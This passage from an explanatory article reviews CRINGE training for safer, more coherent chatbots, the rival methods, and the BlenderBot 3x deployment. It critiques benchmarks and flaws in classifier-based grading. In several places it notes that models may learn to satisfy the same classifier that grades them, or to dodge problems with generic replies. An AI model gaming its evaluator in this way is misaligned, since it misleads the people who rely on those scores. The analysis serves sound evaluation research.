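The other measure was F1, a score for word overlap, on ConvAI2, a collection of friendly chats in which pairs of people get to know each other. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the human reply and the share of the human's words that appear in the model's. If the human wrote "I have two dogs" and the model wrote "I love my dogs too", the two shared words would be 2/5 of the model's reply and 2/4 of the human's, giving an F1 of 44%. Real scores are much lower, around 16%, because most messages have many good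 replies with few words in common.

F1 is meant to detect a model that has become safe by giving useless replies, such as always saying it doesn't know how to respond. But the F1 test covers only friendly chat, so a model could answer every insult with the same stock apology without lowering its score on either safety or F1.

The sample replies in the CRINGE paper suggest some of this. All three begin with "I'm sorry", and one reply to an obscene remark continues, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." Arora and colleagues had noticed that their own model also gave rather generic replies to abuse, and suggested that this might be a good strategy. That seems fair, but neither score measures how well the strategy works.

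### The rival methods

Apart from unlikelihood, the comparison included six other methods. The first three leave the chatbot unchanged and use a separate 300-million-parameter classifier to steer it:

- The reranker takes the ten candidate replies that the chatbot's search procedure produces and picks the one the classifier scores as safest.
- FUDGE works token by token. Its classifier estimates from an unfinished reply whether the whole will turn out safe, and the method multiplies that estimate by the chatbot's own probability for each of its ten most likely next tokens.
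- PACER guides each step in a similar way, then reranks the finished candidates as well.
- DIRECTOR builds the classifier into the chatbot as a second output layer, or head. One head gives each token its usual probability and the other estimates whether the token is acceptable. In the simplest case, the model multiplies the two and rescales. A token with a probability of 0.40 and an acceptability of 0.05 ends up with 0.02 before rescaling, behind one with 0.10 and 0.90.
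- The shared-head version of DIRECTOR uses the same logits for both jobs and adds only two parameters to the chatbot.
- The sigmoid model, adapted from work on machine translation, drops the softmax. Each token gets its own yes-or-no probability, and training pushes it towards one for tokens in good replies and towards zero for negative tokens.

Steering a chatbot with a separate classifier can be slow. In tests by Arora and colleagues, the plain chatbot took 0.23 seconds per reply and DIRECTOR took 0.32, while FUDGE took 2.0 and PACER took 3.7. Training with CRINGE or unlikelihood adds no time per reply.

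### The iterative procedure

The "iterative" in CRINGE's name refers to a loop around the loss:

1. Train the model to completion with the CRINGE loss on the human-labelled data.
2. Use the trained model to write new replies to the prompts in the training data.
3. Label each new reply as good or bad with a classifier trained on the original human labels.
4. Add the labelled replies to the data and train again on the larger set.

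Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated any number of times, though Adolphs and colleagues stopped after two rounds of training. People could do the labelling in step 3, but a classifier is cheaper. The classifier has the same role as the reward model in reinforcement learning, but PPO alternates between generating text and updating the model. Here, the labelling happens once, between two complete training runs, and produces an ordinary set of labelled examples.

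The second round should help because it supplies real replies to toxic comments, whereas the first round had mostly lone messages. It also exposes the model's current mistakes, including any bad substitutes that the first round promoted.

Most of the new examples were probably positive, though. After one round, about 94.5% of the model's replies to toxic test prompts passed the classifier. If the rate was similar on the training prompts, every 1,000 new replies to toxic comments included about 945 positive examples and 55 negative ones. The second round would be largely cross-entropy training on the model's own approved replies. Adolphs and colleagues did not try a second round with the approved replies alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the CRINGE term.

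### Results with Meta's classifier

The test results were as follows, with both scores in per cent.

| Method | Replies classed as safe | F1 in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated chatbot | 59.4 | 15.9 |
| FUDGE | 62.8 | 15.4 |
| PACER | 73.1 | 15.5 |
| Reranker | 74.6 | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR, shared head | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 16.5 |
| Sigmoid model | 94.7 | 16.5 |
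| DIRECTOR | 95.2 | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9 | 16.6 |

The untreated chatbot replied unsafely to four in ten toxic comments. A larger model was no safer by default. In tests by Arora and colleagues, 56% of the replies from a 3-billion-parameter version were judged safe, compared with 61% from the small one.

The reranker's score shows the limits of steering a chatbot without retraining it. The reranker used the same classifier that graded the replies, so it should have chosen a passing candidate whenever there was one. For about a quarter of the toxic comments, then, probably none of the ten candidates was acceptable, so reranking could not help.

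One round of CRINGE only matched the best competing methods. The standard test split of the Wikipedia data has roughly 1,500 offensive comments. If the researchers used all of them, the 0.7-point gap between DIRECTOR and one round of CRINGE amounts to about ten replies. DIRECTOR's score also varied by more than that between studies. Arora and colleagues had reported 90.3%, or 93.3% with an extra term in the loss, and Adolphs and colleagues got 95.2% from their own run.

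After one round each, 5.5% of replies from the CRINGE model were unsafe, compared with 13.3% for unlikelihood. This is the fairest comparison of the two losses, because they also had the same labelled data and a similar range of $\alpha$ values. It doesn't show why CRINGE did better. The contrast with a plausible alternative may have helped, or the stronger push against negative tokens may have been enough.

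CRINGE matched the rival methods after one round of training and beat them after a second. The second round cut unsafe replies from 5.5% to 0.1%, or from about 80 to one or two if the test had 1,500 prompts, without lowering F1.

The training data may explain the small rise in F1 over the untreated chatbot. Dinan and colleagues took their safe examples from ConvAI2, the collection of chats that the F1 test also uses, so methods that trained the chatbot to imitate those examples gave it some practice in the right style. The comparison also lacks a chatbot trained on the positive examples alone, so the gap between 59.4% and 94.5% can't all be credited to learning from negative ones.

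### The same classifier labelled and graded

The main weakness of the 99.9% score is that Adolphs and colleagues used the same classifier to label replies for the second round of training and to grade the final model. The score is the share of replies that pass this classifier, and the second round trained the model to write replies that pass it.

This matters because the classifier can be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 new replies are unsafe, and the classifier flags 15 open insults but misses five sarcastic replies. The second round would penalise the insults and train the model to imitate the sarcasm. A final model that no longer produced insults but was still sarcastic would then score 100%.

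Human judgements suggest that the classifier was too lenient. In a study by Arora and colleagues, people assessed 150 pairs of replies to the Wikipedia comments and judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71%) and 54 of the untreated chatbot's (36%) to be safe. The classifier had rated more than 90% of DIRECTOR's replies and 61% of the chatbot's as safe. Both methods ranked DIRECTOR as safer, but the classifier's figures were about 20 to 25 points higher. The CRINGE paper reports no human ratings for this experiment, but people would probably have judged far fewer than 99.9% of the replies safe.

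Classifiers also flag some harmless replies. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) tested a smaller Meta safety classifier, trained on some of the same data. The classifier flagged 2.2% of a larger BlenderBot's replies in friendly chat, including a remark about preferring whiskey to wine. If the classifier in the CRINGE experiment had a similar rate of false alarms, a model that gave only harmless replies would score about 98%. A score of 99.9% would then mean that the model had also learned to avoid some harmless replies.

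Later work has found the same problem on a larger scale. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied a single toxicity detector, and described how researchers used it both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. Any error in the detector then counts as correct behaviour at both stages. They concluded that a measuring tool must be independent of what it evaluates. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related bias in language models that act as judges. In most of the pairs it tested, the judge favoured a model trained on text that the judge itself had written.

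Using separate classifiers was already an option in 2022. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered a model's output with one classifier and graded it with another. Without the filter, 44% of harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, compared with 5% with it. Even with this precaution, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong filtering, so small differences near the top of an automatic scale may mean little.

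### A check with the Perspective API

Adolphs and colleagues ran a second check with Jigsaw's Perspective API, the detector that Hartmann's team later reviewed. This online service gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In the toolkit that Adolphs's team used, a score above 0.5 counts as toxic. The table gives the percentage of replies to toxic comments that passed, for the validation prompts used to choose each model's settings and for the test prompts.

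| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated chatbot | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Sigmoid model | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| DIRECTOR | 97.7 | 100.0 |

The second round also helps when a different detector scores the replies, reducing the share that are toxic from 2.5% to 0.1%. This suggests that the model learned more than the quirks of Meta's classifier. One round of CRINGE also still does better than unlikelihood on this detector.

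But two rounds of CRINGE, which led DIRECTOR by 1.9 points on the validation prompts, lose that lead on the test prompts, where DIRECTOR scored 100.0% without a second round. That score is a little odd, because DIRECTOR gained 2.3 points between validation and test while no other method moved by more than 1.5. The check supports the claim that both methods nearly eliminate the toxicity Perspective detects, but it doesn't show which method is better.

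Perspective is also a less independent check than it may seem. Jigsaw trained it separately, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version trained on 38 million labelled records derived from the service's own traffic. But Jigsaw also helped create the Wikipedia comment data, and Hartmann and colleagues trace Perspective back to that collaboration, so the two classifiers may well make some of the same errors.

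Perspective also misses much subtle abuse. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* tested it on 500 utterances from the conversations in which crowd workers goaded chatbots. It detected 34.6% of the unsafe ones, while the smaller Meta classifier detected 49.3%. One reason is that Perspective scores a text without its context. The untreated chatbot answered one obscene remark with "that's exactly what I was going to say", which is harmless on its own but offensive as a reply. This may be part of why the untreated chatbot scored 77.2% with Perspective, compared with 59.4% with Meta's classifier.

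The percentages also depend on the version of Perspective that was running at the time. Jigsaw retrained the service without always telling its users. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts that Gehman's team had collected in 2020, 49% fewer were rated toxic (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Comparisons within the table are reasonable if the researchers scored all the models at about the same time, but comparisons with other papers are not. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat the rescoring.

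### No second round for the rivals

Only the CRINGE model got a second round of training, though the same loop could be used with unlikelihood, DIRECTOR and the sigmoid model, which can all train on replies labelled good or bad. Welleck and colleagues had already used unlikelihood to train a model on its own output to reduce repetition. Unlikelihood also had the most room to improve with new examples, since 13.3% of its replies were still unsafe.

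A later experiment suggests that the rivals would also have improved with a second round of training. In the Pairwise CRINGE paper, Xu and colleagues gave DPO a second round on an instruction-following test, and its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. Binary CRINGE's win rate rose less, from 45.9% to 47.7%. The task was different, and the researchers built the new examples from the best- and worst-scoring of four responses to each prompt, so the figures don't directly apply here. Still, the rise from 94.5% to 99.9% is better evidence for retraining on labelled output than for the CRINGE loss itself.

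## Contradictions and human-rated chats: smaller gains

In the toxicity experiment, a second round of training removed nearly all the unsafe replies that remained after the first. Adolphs and colleagues also tried CRINGE on self-contradiction and on unhelpful answers in chats that people had rated. The first round worked well on both, but the second added little, and on unfamiliar topics it seems to have made the results somewhat worse.

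### Contradictions written to order

The examples of contradiction came from DECODE, a dataset by Nie and colleagues. The team showed crowd workers part of a conversation between two people and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. In one case, a speaker calls a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver "disgusting", then says it "sounds delicious to me!" The workers wrote 17,713 such endings, and the team added an equal number of ordinary conversations as positive examples. The example of the stay-at-home mom with no kids comes from a smaller set of chatbot conversations that the team kept for testing.

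The negative examples in the first round were mistakes that people invented, and many were probably ones the model would rarely make. CRINGE has little effect on those, because it penalizes a negative token only slightly when the model already gives the alternative a higher probability. As with toxicity, the second round adds the model's own mistakes.

Adolphs and colleagues trained the same 400-million-parameter chatbot on DECODE, mixed with Reddit conversations and a group of chat datasets including ConvAI2. A classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained on DECODE judged whether each new reply contradicted the conversation. F1 again measured word overlap with human replies in friendly chat. Both scores are percentages.

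| Method | Replies classed as coherent | F1 in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated chatbot | 79.3 | 18.0 |
| Reranker | 87.0 | 17.1 |
| FUDGE | 88.0 | 16.3 |
| PACER | 91.5 | 17.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 92.3 | 18.0 |
| DIRECTOR, shared head | 92.5 | 18.4 |
| Sigmoid model | 93.8 | 18.9 |
| DIRECTOR | 94.7 | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 95.3 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 96.5 | 18.4 |

One round of CRINGE cut the share of contradictory replies from 20.7% to 4.7%, compared with 7.7% for unlikelihood training. A second round reduced the remaining share by only about a quarter, to 3.5%.

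If the researchers used all 4,216 conversations in the DECODE test set, DIRECTOR and one round of CRINGE differ by about 25 replies, which could easily be chance. The second round's gain of about 50 replies is harder to attribute to sampling error, though another training run might have given a different result. The reranker, FUDGE and PACER are at a slight disadvantage in the table because their scores come from the earlier paper by Arora's team, where the untreated chatbot scored only 77.0% and 17.1.

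Adolphs and colleagues found that the second round improved coherence on the validation data but lowered F1 somewhat. The test results show no such drop in F1. The difference is puzzling because ConvAI2's test set was hidden, and Adolphs and colleagues followed the procedure of Arora and colleagues, who always measured F1 on the validation set.

### Contradictions that the classifier misses

The coherence score has the same weakness as the safety score, because the classifier that graded the replies presumably also labelled the replies used in the second round of training. The paper includes no human ratings or second detector for this task.

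An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests how misleading such a score can be. They sampled replies from a 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, and their DECODE classifier flagged 29.0% as contradictory, close to the 31.8% that people found. When the researchers used the classifier to choose the best of several sampled replies, it flagged only 1.1% of the chosen replies, but people still found contradictions in 25.6%. (These rates are high because half the test conversations were ones in which the bot had already contradicted itself.) The classifier was a decent measure until the researchers used it to select replies. CRINGE uses a classifier for training rather than selection, but the true rate of contradiction after two rounds could similarly be well above 3.5%.

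A chatbot can also avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. In one test conversation, it plays someone who can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas, and the other speaker hopes it won't come home broke. Without CRINGE training, the chatbot contradicts itself by replying, "I don't really gamble too much". After one or two rounds of CRINGE, it replies, "That's a good way to look at it!" and asks about the other speaker's hobbies. This avoids the contradiction but drops the subject. The question may be partly due to the decoding settings, which forced every reply to be at least 20 tokens long.

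Researchers still test for self-contradiction, though the examples have become subtler. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating flawed conversations to test AI judges, includes cases where a "primary factor" in one turn becomes "one of several factors" in a later one.

### Chats rated by the people in them

For the third experiment, Adolphs and colleagues used FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), which Xu, Ung and colleagues collected for *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022). Paid crowd workers asked chatbots, most of which could search the internet, for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or a child-friendly resort in the Bahamas. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and explained what was wrong with the unsatisfactory ones. If the problem was neither the search query nor how the bot used the results, the worker wrote a better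 reply, and the conversation continued as if the bot had given it.

Adolphs and colleagues report about 22,000 conversations in FITS, but Xu and colleagues count just over 14,000. The larger number seems to include the first batch twice. In the training split of that batch, workers approved 52% of the bots' replies, so there were many negative examples. Unlike those in DECODE, these were mistakes that chatbots had actually made.

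The researchers used BlenderBot 2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that uses search results to write its replies. They trained it on the rated replies and a set of search-based dialogues, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. They did not change the separate 400-million-parameter model that writes its search queries.

F1 is the main measure here, though it was only a side check in the other two experiments. The reference replies are corrections that workers wrote, so the test covers only moments when a chatbot had failed. The averages below cover a validation set and two test sets, one with topics from the training data and one with new topics. Lower perplexity is better.

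| Method | F1, familiar topics | F1, unseen topics | Average F1 | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| Reranker | 15.8 | 16.3 | 16.0 | – |
| DIRECTOR | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| DIRECTOR, shared head | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

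CRINGE improved on the original BlenderBot 2 by 2.9 points, though some of that gain probably comes from imitating good replies rather than avoiding bad ones. Xu and colleagues had trained the same chatbot on the workers' corrections without negative examples, and their results average about 15.9 with the same weighting. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models separately, but it suggests that negative examples account for more than half of the improvement.

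The case for CRINGE over unlikelihood is weak here. CRINGE leads by 0.3 points on average, but unlikelihood is slightly ahead on unseen topics and has lower perplexity.

### What word overlap can and cannot show

F1 doesn't track the quality of replies closely, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. One worker asked for a good destination that not many people go to, and the reference reply recommends Fort Bragg as "a tucked away location that is great to visit". After one round, CRINGE suggested "germany, france, italy, spain, and portugal". After two, it offered "non-tourist destinations to visit in europe, such as rome, london, venice, santorini". Both answers are wrong. By a simple word count, the first has an F1 of zero, as would a sensible answer such as "Try the Faroe Islands". The second scores about 13% because it contains "to visit". The original BlenderBot 2 ignored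 the question and asked about the user's favourite place, which also scores 13%.

F1 works better on a request for information about German shepherds. The one-round model replied as if it were the person looking for a dog, and its reply scored about 16%. The two-round model's reply, which called the dogs "very loyal and protective of their owners", scored 50%. Averaged over thousands of replies, F1 can therefore show whether a model is getting closer to the subject matter and style of the human answers, but not whether its replies are true or even agree with the reference.

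This last problem matters for contradictions. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) give the reference reply "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", where changing "Yes" to "No" still leaves an F1 of 89%. They also had two people rate replies in 20 ConvAI2 conversations. F1 correlated with one person's ratings at 0.09 and the other's at 0.19, while the two people's ratings correlated at 0.44. The sample is tiny, but *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) had already found weak or no correlation between human judgement and several word-overlap measures.

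The ConvAI2 organisers knew about it too. In *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) answered every message with the same string of common words, "i am you to do and your is like". It scored 20.5 on the validation set, higher than any model in either of the CRINGE paper's ConvAI2 comparisons.

Xu and colleagues found that the methods with the best F1 on FITS usually also had the best human ratings, but not always. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained BlenderBot 2 on good replies and on corrections, some written by people and others by a model. When they used DIRECTOR to add the bad replies as negative examples, F1 on unseen topics fell from 18.5 to 17.7, but the share of replies that people rated as good in live conversations rose from 41.9% to 45.5%.

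### The second round on unseen topics

The second round of CRINGE had a similar effect on F1, which fell from 18.4 to 17.8 on unseen topics and rose from 17.5 to 18.0 on familiar ones. Given the result from Shi's team, the lower F1 score alone doesn't show that users would have liked the model less. Perplexity is stronger evidence of a decline. On unseen topics it rose from 9.6 to 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the original BlenderBot 2, so two rounds of training had made the model worse at predicting what a person would write about a new subject.

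Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause, meaning that the model learned details of its training data that don't carry over to other conversations. This is plausible because the second round generates new replies only to the original training prompts, which adds examples but no new topics. However, perplexity also rose on familiar topics, from 9.3 to 10.1, so unfamiliar topics can't be the whole explanation. Training on its own approved replies may also have made the model too confident in its own phrasing.

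Wrong labels are another possible cause. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a FITS user was satisfied. Averaged over good and bad replies, its accuracy was about 95% when it could read the user's next message, which often contained a complaint, but only about 75% when it had just the conversation and the reply. A newly generated reply has no next message, so any classifier that labels it must also work without one. If the classifier in the CRINGE experiment was no better, a sizeable share of the second round's labels were wrong. Judging whether an answer is helpful is also harder than spotting an insult, which may be why the second round worked so much better on toxicity.

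Better labels and new conversations seem to avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues redeployed their improved chatbots, collected more conversations with human feedback, and retrained DIRECTOR on the larger set. With SeeKeR, another search-based chatbot, F1 rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar topics and from 20.9 to 21.5 on unseen ones.

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) proves that, in the simple case of linear regression, each round of training on a model's own predictions removes some random error but also loses some of the true signal, so total error falls at first and then rises. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how noisy preferences can bias a DPO model in one round, and how that bias can carry over into the next because the model becomes the new reference. CRINGE has no reference model, but its generated examples could pass on errors in a similar way.

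Accuracy on unfamiliar problems does not always drop. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three rounds of DPO without access to the correct answers raised a model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%. The training puzzles involved two or three people, but the model also improved on puzzles with up to eight. Most of the gain came in the first round, and a final round with correct answers raised accuracy to about 53%.

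Adolphs and colleagues suggest using a smaller $\alpha$ or fewer rounds, but this can limit such side effects only if trainers have a test that detects them. F1 on the FITS validation set, which covers familiar topics, rose from 17.2 to 17.3 in the second round. Anyone who chose the number of rounds by that score would have picked two and missed the decline on new topics.

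## BlenderBot 3x: learning from users' thumbs up and down

The raters in the FITS chats were paid workers who judged every reply. Members of the public rate replies only when they choose to, and some try to make the chatbot misbehave. Xu and colleagues built BlenderBot 3x by training on conversations with these users and applying CRINGE to the bad replies. The final model had 175 billion parameters, compared with about 3 billion at most in the original CRINGE experiments.

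### The BlenderBot 3 conversations

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 as a research demonstration for adults in the United States. It was a version of Meta's OPT-175B language model with extra training on dialogue, and it could search the internet and store facts from earlier in a conversation. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down, and a thumbs down opened a menu of reasons. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to retrain the model in large batches rather than update it while people were chatting.

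The experiments used 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, in which the bot wrote nearly 2.8 million replies. Fewer than a third of users rated any replies. Those who did gave about 51,000 thumbs up and 56,000 thumbs down, which covered about 4% of the replies.

Some users tested the bot's limits or insulted it. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which means at least two in a conversation of average length (23 messages). By this rule, 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial, which the paper rounds up to 30%. Lowering the cut-off to 1% would raise the share to 47%.

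Paid annotators then judged about 13,000 messages, with three voting on each. They rated 83% of the bot's replies as good, but only 66% of the users' messages. In adversarial conversations the figures were 77% and 46%. Only 0.6% of the bot's replies were inappropriate in ordinary conversations, and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Its more common faults were talking nonsense and ignoring what the user had just said.

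### How often annotators agreed with users

The annotators also judged more than 9,600 replies that users had already rated. They did not always agree with the users.

| User's reaction | Number of replies | Share that annotators judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
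| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

A thumbs up carries little information, because annotators also approved of most replies that nobody rated. A thumbs down carries more, but it is a poor label on its own, because annotators considered about 49% of the disliked replies good (weighting the four reasons by how often users chose them). If a trainer used every thumbs down as a negative example, CRINGE would penalise these good replies.

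Annotators who disagreed with a user weren't necessarily right, because the user knows what they meant to ask and an outsider reading the conversation may not. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found something similar with AI judges. They had two models revise faulty replies from real chats, with and without seeing the user's written complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

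They then looked only at cases where the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem and the other revision did not. An AI judge that compared the two without seeing the complaint chose the revision that fixed the problem in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are approximate, because another AI judge decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real chats its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. A written complaint also gives much more information than a click. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the user is wrong whenever users and annotators disagree.

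Adversarial users did not seem to lie much in their ratings. In adversarial conversations, annotators approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had given a thumbs up and 76.6% of those that users had not rated. They also agreed with users' thumbs-down ratings about as often as in ordinary conversations.

### Turning sparse ratings into labels

To get labels for the other 96% of replies, Xu and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter reward model to predict whether the latest message in a conversation is good or bad. They compared several combinations of the 94,428 user ratings and 22,928 paid annotations they had available. The scores below are percentages of correct predictions. The middle column uses only messages on which all three annotators agreed, so it leaves out the hardest cases. The safety test uses messages from an existing dataset.

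| Training labels | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| Users' ratings, without unreliable users | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| Paid annotations | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| Paid annotations and filtered users' ratings | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Paid annotations, users' ratings and safety datasets | 87.5 | 98.2 |

User ratings alone were enough to train a usable classifier, but paid annotations required far fewer examples. The reward model reached 82.5% accuracy on validation data with 1,931 annotated examples, compared with 80.7% with about 80,000 user ratings. Adding the ratings to those 1,931 examples raised accuracy to 83.8%. With 7,724 or more annotated examples, adding the ratings made almost no difference.

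This comparison favours the annotations because annotators doing the same task also supplied the test labels. Where users and annotators disagree, a reward model that learned what users like would score lower. Xu and colleagues chose the version in the last row for most of their later experiments, accepting slightly lower general accuracy for a large gain on safety.

### Removing unreliable users

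The filter in the second row came from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. It rests on the idea that someone who gives one false rating has probably given others:

1. Divide the ratings into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the others.
2. Use that classifier to predict the ratings in the part it has not seen.
3. For each user, work out what share of their ratings differ from the predictions.
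4. If the share is above a chosen threshold, discard everything that user rated.

Ju and colleagues tested this on messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on this data had a 31% error rate. Discarding suspicious users reduced it to 23%. A gentler version, which can keep more users but also removes individual suspicious labels, reduced it to 12%. Knowing exactly which labels were false would have reduced it to 8%.

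When all the users were honest, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 6% by throwing away good data. It did more harm when trolls wrote subtly offensive messages and labelled them safe, raising the error rate from 21% to 38%.

Xu and colleagues used the version that discards whole users, and it improved the reward model by only 1.3 points. One likely reason is that most people rated few messages. Conversations with at least one rating contain about 2.5 on average, whereas the simulated users had each labelled about ten messages. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, its labels will conflict with at least one rating from 36% of honest users who gave two, which makes it hard to distinguish them from trolls.

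### Comparing the labels on a smaller model

Training a 175-billion-parameter model is expensive, so Xu and colleagues first compared their options on the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They measured the percentage of its replies that the reward model classified as good, and their word overlap (F1) with replies written by members of the research lab. Every row from the third onward also includes the public datasets from the second row.

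| Data added to BlenderBot 3's training | Reward-model score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3 | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets, with CRINGE | 82.9 | 16.29 |
| All users' messages, treated as good | 79.0 | 15.27 |
| All the bot's replies, treated as good | 84.2 | 16.63 |
| Replies that users rated, with CRINGE | 85.1 | 15.22 |
| Replies labelled by a reward model trained on user ratings, with CRINGE | 89.5 | 16.78 |
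| Only the replies that the full reward model labelled good | 90.3 | 16.64 |
| Good and bad replies from the full reward model, with CRINGE | 90.4 | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5 | 17.76 |

The public datasets, which include the contradictions from DECODE and the bad replies from FITS, did not help. Xu and colleagues suggest that these datasets were too different from what people said to BlenderBot 3. Training the model to imitate the users made it worse, unsurprisingly, since annotators disliked a third of their messages. Training it to imitate all the bot's old replies helped slightly.

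Using the raw ratings with CRINGE raised the reward-model score by 1.8 points over the baseline but lowered F1 by 1.3. This fits the annotators' finding that about half of the disliked replies were good. Also, only about 107,000 of the nearly 2.8 million replies were rated.

Labeling the replies with a reward model trained only on the same user ratings raised the score from 85.1 to 89.5. This model could label replies that nobody had rated and average out some of the errors in individual ratings. The full reward model, which also used paid annotations, added less than a point to this. Even that gap may overstate the value of the annotations, because the full reward model was also used to grade the results, which gave its own labels an advantage.

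#### The contribution of the negative examples

The table includes a model trained only on the positive examples, a comparison missing from the toxicity experiment. This model scored 90.3, and adding the negative examples with CRINGE raised the score to 90.4, so nearly all of the first round's gain of about 7 points came from imitating good replies.

The reward model's "bad" labels still helped by identifying which replies to leave out. Imitating all the bot's replies gave a score of 84.2, while imitating only the approved ones gave 90.3. Also penalising the rejected replies, which requires CRINGE, added another 0.1.

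By contrast, most of the gain in F1 came from the negative examples. F1 rose from 16.52 to 16.64 with the positive examples alone and to 17.48 with both kinds. The negative examples may have improved something that the reward model could not detect. But F1 and human ratings can disagree, as they did on FITS, and without human ratings of these two models, how much the negative examples helped is unclear.

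Wrong labels may partly explain why the negative examples had only a small effect on the reward-model score. Suppose that 17% of replies are bad, as the annotators found, and that the reward model is right 87.5% of the time on good and bad replies alike. Of every 1,000 replies, it would label about 148 bad ones and 104 good ones as bad. Roughly 40% of the negative examples would then be good replies, while only about 3% of the positive examples would be bad. The difference arises because bad replies are fairly rare.

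The second round, which added the model's own labelled replies, raised the score to 94.5. The paper's text gives 90.4 for this result, but that is the one-round figure in its table. As in the toxicity experiment, the same reward model labelled the new replies and scored the final model, and there was no second round with positive examples alone. The gain could therefore come from CRINGE, from imitating better replies, or from learning to produce replies that this classifier scores highly.

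### Three rounds at 175 billion parameters

For the full-size model, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-175B on BlenderBot 3's original tasks and the deployment conversations, using CRINGE for the negative examples. The labels came from the reward model and an updated safety classifier. They also discarded positive examples from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages.

People graded these results, which makes them more convincing than the scores for the smaller model. Annotators judged each model's replies in 213 conversations with safe contexts, none of which were used to train the reward model. The table shows the percentage of good replies and the most common faults.

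| Model | Good | Nonsensical | Off topic | Ignores last message | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| One round | 88.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Two rounds | 90.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Three rounds | 94.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Over three rounds, the share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. The first round mainly kept the bot on topic. Nonsense became slightly more common in that round and fell below its original level only in the third.

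The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but the gains from individual rounds are less certain. If the annotators judged 500 replies from each model, two models could differ by up to about 4 points by chance, which is more than the gain from any single round.

The labelling rules also changed after the first round. Xu and colleagues examined the model's errors and found that the reward model was missing some bad replies. They added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and began accepting a label only if the reward model gave it a probability above 80%. By the calculation above, a stricter threshold should remove many good replies from the negative examples. The rise from 88.7% to 94.4% therefore reflects both extra rounds and better labels, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

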